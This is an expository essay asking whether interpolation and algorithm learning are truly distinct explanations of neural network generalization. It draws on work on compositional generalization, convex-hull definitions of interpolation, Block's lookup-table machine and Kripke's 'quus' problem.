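# Are interpolation and algorithm learning distinct explanations of how neural networks generalize?

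## Two explanations for the same success

Neural networks, the systems behind current language models and image recognizers, often generalize well, meaning they give correct answers on inputs they did not see during training. Researchers explain this in two ways. One is that the training examples surrounded or resembled the new input, and the network filled in the answer from them. The other is that the network learned a general procedure and applied it, as someone who knows long division can divide numbers they have never seen. There is an argument that any network that fits the second explanation also fits the first. If it is correct, it is unclear what it means to choose between these seemingly rival explanations.

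### Training, testing and representation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs on a set of examples, usually inputs paired with desired outputs, come close to the desired ones. A good match on these training data does not show that the network will do well on new examples, because a table listing every training pair would match perfectly. Developers therefore hold some examples back as test data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats correct predictions on such unseen cases as a sign that a network has picked up real regularities. Manning's textbook chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning* warns that developers who tune a model against its test data will misjudge how well it generalizes.

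Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers and outputs a probability that it shows a cat. The numbers in between are activations, and the list (or vector) of activations at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. It often helps to divide a network into two trained parts, an encoder that computes the representation and a readout that turns it into an answer in a simple last step. In symbols, f(x) = r(φ(x)), where x is the input, φ the encoder and r the readout.

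Much of the dispute concerns compositional generalization, which means correct answers on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a network on some sequences of small text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and then giving it new sequences. Training data cannot supply every combination, because filling K places from M parts gives on the order of M^K arrangements. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that even LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

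### Gaps that close and gaps that stay open

The gap between a network's accuracy on familiar combinations and on new ones sometimes closes as networks grow. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial families of tasks. Each task combined a few modules from a common set, and the researchers withheld some of the combinations from training. Given enough training tasks, ordinary feedforward networks did better on the withheld combinations as the researchers added neurons and layers. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on new combinations (where 1 means perfect prediction) was at least 0.95 for all six ways of specifying the task to the network. Even a large network will generally fail on tasks that contain a module missing from its training.

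Other gaps remain even in much larger networks. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained networks on chains of randomly filled lookup tables, where the only regularity is that some fragments of the input behave alike. On a plain two-step chain, networks given enough data reached almost perfect accuracy on new combinations. When one input symbol fed into both steps, the same training failed even with nearly every possible combination in the training data, and increasing the network's size to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. Extremely long training did eventually raise accuracy to 96%.

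In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, networks trained only on final outputs seemed to handle many new sequences of operations. But their accuracy dropped to near zero when the test excluded every sequence that computed the same overall function as a training sequence. Networks with four times as many layers showed similar trends. Networks that learned to write out each intermediate result did much better on new sequences of the same length.

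Whether larger models handle new combinations better also depends on how developers adapt them. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues on turning sentences into structured representations of their meaning. After fine-tuning, which is further training on the task, larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the prompt contained examples instead, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

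### The coverage account and the algorithmic account

On the coverage account, a model succeeds on a new input because its training data included sufficiently similar examples. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) apply a strong version of this view to both brains and artificial networks. They argue that a network with enough parameters and densely sampled data does not need to model the rules that generated the data. In their view, it predicts well wherever new cases fall among old ones, a region they call the interpolation zone. Sampling more of the world widens this zone until interpolation resembles extrapolation, which is prediction beyond the range of the training cases. Their main illustration is FaceNet, a face recognizer trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It also works on people absent from the training set, which they attribute to how densely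 the set sampled the ways faces vary.

On the algorithmic account, a model succeeds because it runs a procedure that works for all inputs of that kind. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, asks whether transformers, the architecture of most language models, can learn a rule that no training example displays or can only predict from similarity to examples. Freeborn illustrates the contrast with two ways of predicting the position of Mars. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between his accurate records of where the planet had been, while Johannes Kepler could derive its position from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The two methods would give much the same answer for nights close to Brahe's observations.

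Training rewards only correct outputs, but one reason it could arrive at something like Kepler's ellipse is that such a solution can need a much smaller network than memorization does. To memorize every task in a compositional family, a network needs capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules. Redhardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these families, a network can approximate all the tasks to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. They interpret their experiments as evidence that deep networks tend toward the simpler solution.

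The two accounts therefore differ on why a gap closes. On the coverage account, it closes because richer training data leave fewer new inputs without close relatives, and a bigger network helps mainly by fitting those data better. On the algorithmic account, it closes because the network has learned the right procedure, and data and size matter to the extent that they make that procedure easier to learn. The experiments by Redhardt and colleagues fit either account. Accuracy rose with network size even though size also makes memorizing easier, which favors the algorithmic account. Accuracy also depended on which combinations the training data contained, as one would expect on the coverage account.

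### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it might add digit by digit and carry, or look up sums in a table. At the implementation level, it might be made of gears or circuits.

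The scheme also fits more complex cases, such as language. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of someone who thinks the purpose of language is to structure thought. At the algorithmic level, that person might suppose that a language processor builds syntax trees by parsing, without specifying the machinery that does it.

The algorithmic account belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. The coverage account is harder to place, because the availability of similar examples is a fact about the training data, and Marr's levels describe a system rather than its history. The availability of examples explains a success only together with the claim that the network answers by similarity, which is also a claim at the algorithmic level. Answering from the nearest stored example is an algorithm in Marr's sense, but the "algorithmic account" is the narrower claim that the network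 runs a general procedure for the task. The two accounts may not differ at the computational level, since both are compatible with the network adding numbers correctly. Neither specifies particular weights or units at the implementation level, though evidence from that level may help to show which procedure a network runs.

Psychologists had a similar debate about whether people generalize by abstracting a rule or by comparing new cases with remembered examples. In 1999 Tenenbaum argued that both are special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how probable the examples make them. On that view, the distinction between rules and similarity might not be fundamental at the computational level but could still be useful at the algorithmic level.

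### The argument that the accounts collapse

Even at the algorithmic level, the two accounts may come to the same thing. The argument has three premises.

1. Nearness: to interpolate is to answer from training cases that lie close to the new input in the model's representation.
2. Freedom: training produces the representation, which may be any function of the input.
3. Existence: for any procedure there is a representation in which inputs with the same answer lie close together.

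One can therefore describe any success achieved by a procedure as interpolation, in the sense used in the nearness premise.

The nearness premise places interpolation in a learned space rather than in the raw input, where it often makes no sense. The pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits, for example, is usually not a digit. Manning describes deep networks as interpolating along a learned surface, or manifold, on which every point between two digits is a plausible digit. Hasson and colleagues describe face recognition the same way. FaceNet turns an image of 145,200 numbers into a representation of 128. Training moves images of the same person closer together in this representation and images of different people farther apart, so a new photograph lands near others of the same person. Under some other definitions of interpolation, the argument would fail at this step.

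An encoder does not have to preserve the similarities visible in the input. Chang and colleagues examined a network that had learned their two-step chain and found that its representations of symbol pairs formed tight clusters when the pairs led to the same intermediate result. Because the lookup tables were random, these pairs had nothing in common on the surface. They shared their effect on the answer, and training had built a representation that placed inputs close together according to that effect.

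The existence premise has a short proof. For any procedure P, let the representation of each input be the procedure's answer, φ(x) = P(x). All inputs with the same answer then sit at the same point, so copying the answer of the nearest training case is always correct, provided the training data include at least one case with that answer. One example is deciding whether a three-bit string contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a string's closest neighbors in the raw input all have the opposite answer. But if the encoder maps each string to its parity, the eight strings fall on two points, and one odd and one even training example are enough to classify them all. Gray, who uses this kind of task to argue against interpolation, grants that one could always design such a representation by hand, but replies that building it already requires knowing the answer.

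Suppose a network computes parity correctly for every string, by whatever procedure. Its encoder may have learned to group odd strings together and even strings together. If so, its readout answers for a new string from the nearest training cases, and by the nearness premise it interpolates. The coverage account is then true of the network, because the training set contained sufficiently similar examples, as measured in the learned representation. The algorithmic account is also true of it. Both accounts predict the same answers, so no test of those answers could separate them. Before deep learning, Hahn and Chater raised a similar worry in *Similarity and rules* (1998), where they asked whether similarity-based and rule-based processes are distinct at all, and whether experiments could tell them apart.

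### What turns on the answer

The two explanations differ on when more data should fix a failure. If networks succeed because their training examples cover the inputs they are tested on, fixing a failure takes examples near the inputs that fail, and more examples of what the network already handles will help little. Uselis and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers that had to name two properties of an object, such as its color and its shape. Adding images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new combinations, but adding more values of each property and more of their combinations did. If networks succeed by learning procedures, a limited but well-chosen set of examples might be enough for a whole class of inputs, and a persistent failure would suggest that training did not find the right procedure.

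Both patterns may occur within one line of work. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on harder problems with labels assembled from the models' own answers to easier ones. In a task about the longest run in a sequence, the assembled labels never contained runs longer than those in the pieces, and accuracy on longer runs fell sharply. But in an arithmetic task, the models may have transferred carrying to digit positions where the supervision had not shown it.

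The two explanations also affect how far a developer can trust a model on untested inputs. A developer can test a few thousand inputs, but users will supply millions of others. If the model runs a correct general procedure, success on a fair sample is good evidence that it will handle the rest, including inputs unlike any in the sample. If it relies on nearby training examples instead, that success is evidence only about inputs close to those examples, and Freeborn warns that such a system may fail catastrophically in a new setting. Ku and colleagues cite a case from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. Someone who had tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count.

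Gray adds the longer-range concern that if models can only recombine patterns from their training data, those patterns limit what they can do, however large they become. The collapse argument, if sound, complicates all of these inferences, because knowing that a network "interpolates" in its own representation would not be enough to predict where it will fail or whether it has such a limit. One would need to know which inputs the representation places close together, including inputs nobody has tested.

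## What counts as interpolation

Whether the collapse argument works depends on what "interpolate" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. It can mean that a model fits its training data exactly, or that it predicts by averaging training answers, with more weight on similar examples. It can also mean that a new input lies inside the region that the training inputs enclose, or that it lies near training inputs on some low-dimensional surface. A model can interpolate in one sense but not another, so two people who disagree about whether networks interpolate may both be right.

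### Exact fits and weighted averages

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses "interpolation" to mean that a model reproduces every training answer exactly, including any random errors in those answers. Large neural networks often fit their training data this way and still perform well on new data, although statistics textbooks long treated such a fit as a sign that a model would do badly. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) points to an earlier example, the nearest-neighbor rule, which stores all the training examples and copies the answer of the closest one. Under some smoothness assumptions, and with unlimited data, its error is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

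Interpolation in this sense does not distinguish the coverage account from the algorithmic account. If the training answers contain no errors, a lookup table and a program that runs the correct procedure both fit them exactly.

Weighted averaging concerns how a model forms its prediction, f(x) = Σ w(x, xᵢ) yᵢ, where yᵢ is the answer to training input xᵢ and the weight w depends on how similar xᵢ is to the new input x. The nearest-neighbor rule is the special case in which the closest example gets all the weight. If the weights are never negative and add up to one, no prediction can fall outside the range of the training answers. One can rewrite some trained networks in a related form, with a kernel measuring similarity. From that point of view, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes extrapolation failures to inputs that use feature directions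 the training data did not fill. In its experiments with handwritten digits, training separated the digits the network had seen, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed entangled.

### The convex hull

The other two senses concern where the new input lies. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are nonnegative and sum to one. If the training inputs are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), their hull is the triangle with these corners. The point (1, 1) is inside, because it is half of the first corner plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside, because no point in the triangle has coordinates that add up to more than 4.

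Each coordinate of (3, 3) is still between 0 and 4, so a check of one coordinate at a time would put it within the training range. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses this kind of check, counting test inputs as interpolation if they come from the same range as the training inputs, 0 to 1 in every coordinate. With many random points in two dimensions, the hull fills nearly the whole square and the two tests mostly agree, but this isn't true in high dimensions. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a proof that the hull of random points fills most of a d-dimensional cube only once there are about 2.14^d of them, which is roughly 10³³ points for 100 dimensions. With any realistic amount of data, almost every test point in such a cube would count as interpolation under the range test and extrapolation under the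 hull test.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the hull definition and argued that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. A point is inside the hull only if no flat cut separates it from all the training points, and there are many more directions for such a cut in higher dimensions. Their main theorem concerns N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 10¹³ when d is 100.

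They also state that the probability goes to 1 above this threshold, but this half of the theorem is wrong. The probability equals the expected share of the ball that the hull fills. Frieze and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Pivovarov that this share still goes to 0 when N is below about d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 dimensions. The correction strengthens the case against hull membership.

This problem can persist even when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, as real data may. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. They also cropped or shrank images from several collections to vary the number of pixels. The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels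 increased, and was close to zero well before the images reached full size.

They also tried learned features, the 512 activations that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes before its final step. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull when they kept 10, 20 or 30 of these features, chosen at random.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
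| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull in all 512 features is also inside it in any 30 of them, so the shares for the full representation cannot exceed those in the last column. This network learned its features from ImageNet, but *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) reports the same outcome for a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves.

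A test image can lie outside the hull without being far from it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), the CIFAR-10 test image farthest from the training hull was about 3,500 units away in pixel space, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. The paper concludes that classifiers have to extrapolate, but only moderately.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate almost all the time, so hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalize, and that the field needs better geometric definitions. Their result is stronger as a criticism of the hull test than as evidence of what networks can do. The eight three-bit strings in the parity example are the corners of a cube, and each corner lies outside the hull of the other seven. A model trained on seven of the strings would therefore extrapolate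 to the eighth whether it counted the ones or copied the answer of a neighboring string.

### Measuring in a latent space

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but argues that Balestriero and colleagues applied it in the wrong space. Suppose two units in a network respond to one underlying quantity, such as the angle of a line, each most strongly at a different angle. If the training set contains two angles, every angle between them is inside the hull on the scale of angles. But if we plot one unit's activity against the other's, the angles form a curve. The angles in between no longer fall on the straight segment that joins the two training points, so they are outside the hull even though the inputs are the same.

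To look for such an underlying space, he trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 activations in the layer just before the output. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. When he fed the reconstructed activations back into the classifier, four to eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy. In these compressed spaces, which he calls latent spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the training hull. More accurate classifiers needed latent spaces with fewer dimensions.

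The result depends on how many numbers the autoencoder keeps. With 16, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, even though 16 numbers also preserve the classifier's accuracy. A researcher can argue for using the smallest space that preserves accuracy, but that is still a choice.

In the 16-dimensional case, Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside the hull. The distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right, and hull membership added little reliable information. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, even inside the hull. The classifier was usually right about images just outside the hull if they were close to training examples. Accuracy also fell with distance in the original 128 activations. He counts this as interpolation, in line with the deep learning researcher François Chollet's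 idea of "local generalization", in which models do well close to their training data.

Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions by deep networks are close to interpolation on the latent surface but are extrapolation by the hull test. The collapse argument depends on the nearness sense of interpolation. In the representation used to prove the existence premise, a new input lands exactly on a training case, so it counts as interpolation by either nearness or the hull test. The two senses can differ in the representations of trained networks. If the nearness premise were about hulls, the image results would count against it for most new inputs.

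According to *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, in high dimensions a point's nearest and farthest neighbors can be almost equally far from it, which makes methods based on neighborhoods sensitive to modeling choices that the data do not settle. Anyone who claims that a network answers from nearby examples therefore has to specify the representation and the measure of distance.

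### One input, several labels

An experiment by Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, shows how much the label "interpolation" depends on how we describe the inputs. They trained networks to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π (about −3.14 to 3.14) and tested them between π and 3π. The test input x = 7 is outside the training range as a number. But we can also describe each input by the pair (sin x, cos x), a position on a circle. On the circle, 7 falls at the same place as about 0.72, which is well inside the training range and has training inputs close by on both sides.

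Applying the hull test to these pairs changes the label again. The hull of a finite training set on the circle is a polygon, so a new point on the circle falls just outside it unless that point coincides with a training point. The same input is therefore an extrapolation on the number line, an interpolation along the circle and an extrapolation in the plane. On a closed surface, even "between" can be unclear. Ord (2024) observes in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that a polygon drawn on a sphere divides it into two finite parts, either of which might count as the inside.

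Changing the description of the input from x to the circle coordinates reduced the error on the test range from 155.9% to 0.3%. The two networks were otherwise identical and did equally well on the training range. By supplying these coordinates, the researchers also supplied the information that the function repeats. The training range alone could not have shown this, because a ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the sine there and diverges from it outside.

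Aguilar and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for noisy data. If two functions have a typical gap of ε on the training range, any test based on n examples with noise of size σ has, for at least one of the functions, a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of identifying it correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When √n·ε/σ is 0.2, the limit is 54%, only slightly better than guessing.

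A good description does not always bring the test inputs inside the training range. In another of their experiments, models learned x² from inputs between 1 and 2 and were tested on inputs between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of the inputs and answers turns the curve into a straight line, but the test inputs, now between 0.69 and 2.30, still lie outside the training range of 0 to 0.69. Linear regression extended the line with an error of 3.2%. With the same description, TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that does not extrapolate beyond its training inputs, had an error of 85.4%.

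The linear regression succeeded far from its training data, even in the representation it used. The proof of the existence premise does not cover this case, because it requires a training case with the same answer, and x² never exceeds 4 on the training range. So the collapse argument is strongest for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as parity, and weaker for tasks that require answers of a size that did not appear in training.

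### Whether the distinction dissolves in high dimensions

Some recent work keeps the boundary but adjusts it. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) defines the training region as the smallest convex region containing a chosen high percentage of the training inputs, so that a few outliers do not stretch it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) looks at the pieces that make up a network's function. Networks that replace negative values with zero divide the input space into regions and apply a linear formula in each. There are no training points beyond the data to create more regions, so the outermost regions extend forever and the network keeps applying the same formulas there. If such a network learns x² between −3 and 3, it continues in a straight line outside that range while the true curve bends away. More data inside the range improves the placement of the pieces there but does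 not add any outside it.

Ma and Shi (2025), in *Deep Manifold Part 2*, make the more radical claim that the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation "dissolves" in the near-infinite dimensions in which large networks learn. They argue that both become movement within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of points one can reach by adding and scaling them. Their formal argument is that the convex hull lies within the span as the span's dimension grows. But the hull lies within the span in every dimension, as the triangle above lies within the plane, and its edge is still definite. The theorem about random points in a ball suggests instead that the hull test remains well defined in high dimensions but stops being informative, because almost all new points fall outside the hull.

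The span does not contain every possible input either. If all the training points lie on one line in a plane, a new point may lie off that line. Ord calls prediction at such points hyperpolation. In his scheme, interpolation is prediction inside the convex hull, extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, which allows negative weights as long as all the weights sum to one, and hyperpolation is prediction outside the affine hull. Merging interpolation and extrapolation would still leave hyperpolation unexplained.

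Ma and Shi could reply that the boundary becomes less important in practice. The image experiments support them if the boundary is the convex hull, but not if it is defined by nearness, because the accuracy of Bonnasse-Gahot's classifiers fell with distance from the training data even in 128 dimensions.

Some mathematical work on functions of infinitely many variables also keeps the training and test regions separate. *Into the danger zone* (2026) finds that, for certain classes of functions, extrapolation increases the error relatively less in infinitely many dimensions than in finitely many. In finitely many dimensions, the error inside the training distribution can shrink exponentially, and stable extrapolation slows this to a power law. In infinitely many dimensions, the error already follows a power law inside the training distribution, and stable extrapolation may only make the exponent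 smaller.

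## What counts as having learned an algorithm

The algorithmic account also depends on what we mean by "learned". "The network learned addition" can mean that it gives the right sums, or that it gets them in a particular way. A mathematical function is only the set of pairs that match each input with its output. A procedure is a finite set of instructions for getting from the input to the output, and many procedures can compute the same function, like the two ways Marr's cash register might add.

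### Adding ten-digit numbers

In one task in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), networks add two numbers between 0 and 10¹⁰ − 1. Each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so a table of the whole function would have 10²⁰ entries.

School addition needs far fewer. Each step, working from right to left, takes the two digits in a column and the carry from the previous column, and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. With ten options for each digit and two for the carry, a table for this step has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. In 67 + 15, the entry for 7, 5 and no carry gives 2 and a carry of 1, and the entry for 6, 1 and a carry of 1 gives 8 and no carry. The same 200 entries work for any number of columns.

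A network that solves almost all ten-digit addition problems cannot have memorized them. The same study trained networks on up to 500,000 three-digit multiplications, half the number of possible problems. For ten-digit addition, 500,000 examples would be one in 200 trillion of the possible problems. Storing all 10²⁰ sums would also take about 3 × 10²¹ bits, roughly 200 million times the capacity of a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters.

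This counting argument excludes plain memorization, but not the many schemes that share some structure across problems. A network could have a separate 200-entry table for each of the ten columns, which would not cover an eleventh column, or it could add two digits at a time with a 20,000-entry table.

It could also take a shortcut with the carries, deciding whether a carry enters a column by looking only at the three columns to the right. This goes wrong only if the digits in each of those three columns add up to 9 and a carry arrives from farther right. A column of random digits adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the shortcut gives the right answer to more than 99.6% of random ten-digit problems. But it fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry must travel through every column. Similarly, according to *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a 2015 network called the Neural GPU handled random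 binary arithmetic problems 100 times longer than its training examples, but later tests exposed failures on long carries.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Even a table too large to build can help clarify what a procedure is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used one to argue that the right behavior is not enough for intelligence. He was arguing against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation people could type in an hour where one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that starts with the exchange so far and types the next line.

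This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only replays what its programmers thought of. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Similarly, a full table and column addition give the same answers to all 10²⁰ problems, but only column addition involves carrying. So if the algorithmic account is a claim about how a network gets its answers, perfect accuracy does not prove it.

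One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since by an estimate Block considers, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence means. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) asked what is physically possible given the limits on storing and transmitting information. In a summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he estimates that the longest test such a machine could pass would last a few seconds, so behavior can rule out a pure lookup table in a real machine.

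It is less clear what else compactness can establish. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the idea that it separates minds from lookup tables. A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To explain how a compact program could do as well, one would have to suppose that it represents concepts and reasons with them. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but does not commit himself to it. Block argues that anyone who adds compactness to the definition of intelligence has already accepted a condition on internal processing. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer that simulated every particle in a person's body might avoid exponential growth and answer just as the person would, but he thinks it would not be intelligent.

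Other critics reject Block's conclusion about the table or his reason for it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that any machine with a limited lifetime has a finite number of possible states, so an automatic process could turn a computational model of a person into a table that gives the same replies. He sees such a table as an optimized version of the model and thinks we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the model.

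McDermott's argument applies only partly to addition. If someone filled in the table's 10²⁰ entries by column addition, that would explain why the entries are correct, but looking one up would still involve no carrying. Nobody gives a network the full table, so if the network correctly answers problems outside its training set, it must get those answers without looking them up.

### Kripke's "quus"

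Block's machine gives acceptable answers in every case. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty, which is that the answers anyone has given so far fit more than one function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and define a function called "quus":

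x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All of this person's past answers fit quus as well as plus. The person says 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always meant quus by "plus". The skeptic demands a fact that makes it true that the person meant plus, and does not doubt the person's memory or arithmetic.

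In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the problem to language models. A model's training data correspond to the person's past sums, and a test set only adds another finite list. They conclude that passing such a test does not by itself show that the model has acquired the rule. One can check a network's answer to 68 + 57, but countless functions agree with addition on every problem one tries and differ from it on others.

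Training can produce such functions. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) gives an example that it calls "a quus found by training". Machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols gave correct sums at those lengths. When they added two 100-bit numbers, their error rate was between 4 and 11% for the lowest four bits but between 37 and 49% past the twentieth bit, compared with 50% for guessing.

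One reply to Kripke is that plus is simpler than quus. Quus needs an extra clause, and the philosopher David Lewis thought this made it a less natural thing to mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two objections. The first is that it is not obvious what makes one mathematical function more natural than another. The second is that people seem to know what they mean without working out which hypothesis best fits their past usage. The second objection matters less for networks, because nobody relies on a network to know which function it computes. But simplicity helps only if training favors the functions that we find simple, and for the binary adders it did not.

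Another reply counts the answers a person would give as well as those they have given. One problem is that people have no disposition to answer sums too long to read in a lifetime. Another is that someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine the function, 28 is the correct value of the function that person is computing, and we cannot call it a mistake.

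Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, discusses a version that appeals to small dispositions, such as adding two digits and carrying. These are the same in every column and involve a table short enough to check completely, so the skeptic can dispute little about them. He objects that adding also requires taking the columns in order, which no finite person could do for a trillion columns. He argues that imagining a person with unlimited memory would not help, because one can imagine such a person in many ways, and choosing the one who adds assumes the answer. He proposes describing the actual person while leaving out the limits.

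We can also examine a device's mechanism. If it adds column by column and no part of it checks for 57, it seems to be computing plus. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports Kripke's response from a 1984 lecture. Every physical machine eventually breaks down, so none gives the right answer to every problem. We call these failures malfunctions because we know which program the machine is supposed to run, but we wouldn't know this about a machine that fell from the sky. It might be multiplying imperfectly, or it might be performing "nultiplication", which gives the product if the numbers are below some bound larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and 0 otherwise. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) replied that a minor elaboration of the standard account of physical computation avoids the problem without circularity.

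Looking at the mechanism is the most useful reply to Kripke for explaining a network's successes, even if he is right. A network that computes quus has to treat numbers from 57 upward differently, and researchers can look for the part that does so. They could not tell addition from a function that differs from it only on numbers too large for the network to take in, but that difference would not affect any answer the network could give.

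A finite test can be conclusive if we know enough about the mechanism. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* proves this for its own machines. For each procedure it considers, there is an input length beyond which no new kinds of situation arise, so a machine that matches the procedure on every input up to that length will also match it on all longer inputs within the machine's range. Training on inputs of up to five symbols was enough for the machines to reverse sequences of a million symbols, but training on up to ten was not enough for binary addition.

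### Finite machines and general procedures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window holds a limited number of them. With V different tokens and room for n, there are about Vⁿ possible inputs. The model's internal numbers also have limited precision. It therefore computes a finite function, which an enormous table could match exactly. If "general" meant correct for infinitely many inputs, neither a real network nor a person could learn a general procedure.

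A machine with limited memory can sometimes handle inputs of any length. Burgess mentions that finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, can add but cannot multiply. An automaton that receives the digits column by column from the right only has to store the carry, so it can add numbers of any length. Multiplication needs memory that grows with the length of the numbers.

Anyone who claims that a network runs a general procedure therefore has to state the limits, as in "correct for all numbers that fit in the context window", or describe an idealized network without them. Many theorems about transformers are about idealized networks. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a construction by Pérez and colleagues in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited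 memory, generating one output for each step of the machine.

But this construction assumes unlimited precision and a context window that grows with the computation, according to *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026). *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) notes that its results on the limits of infinite-precision transformers do not carry over directly to finite precision. Also, a proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them.

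The idealization can still be the better description of a finite system. Savitch's *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* shows that many finite languages have shorter descriptions when treated as samples of an infinite language. Similarly, in column addition, "continue until the digits run out" is shorter than separate instructions for each of ten columns.

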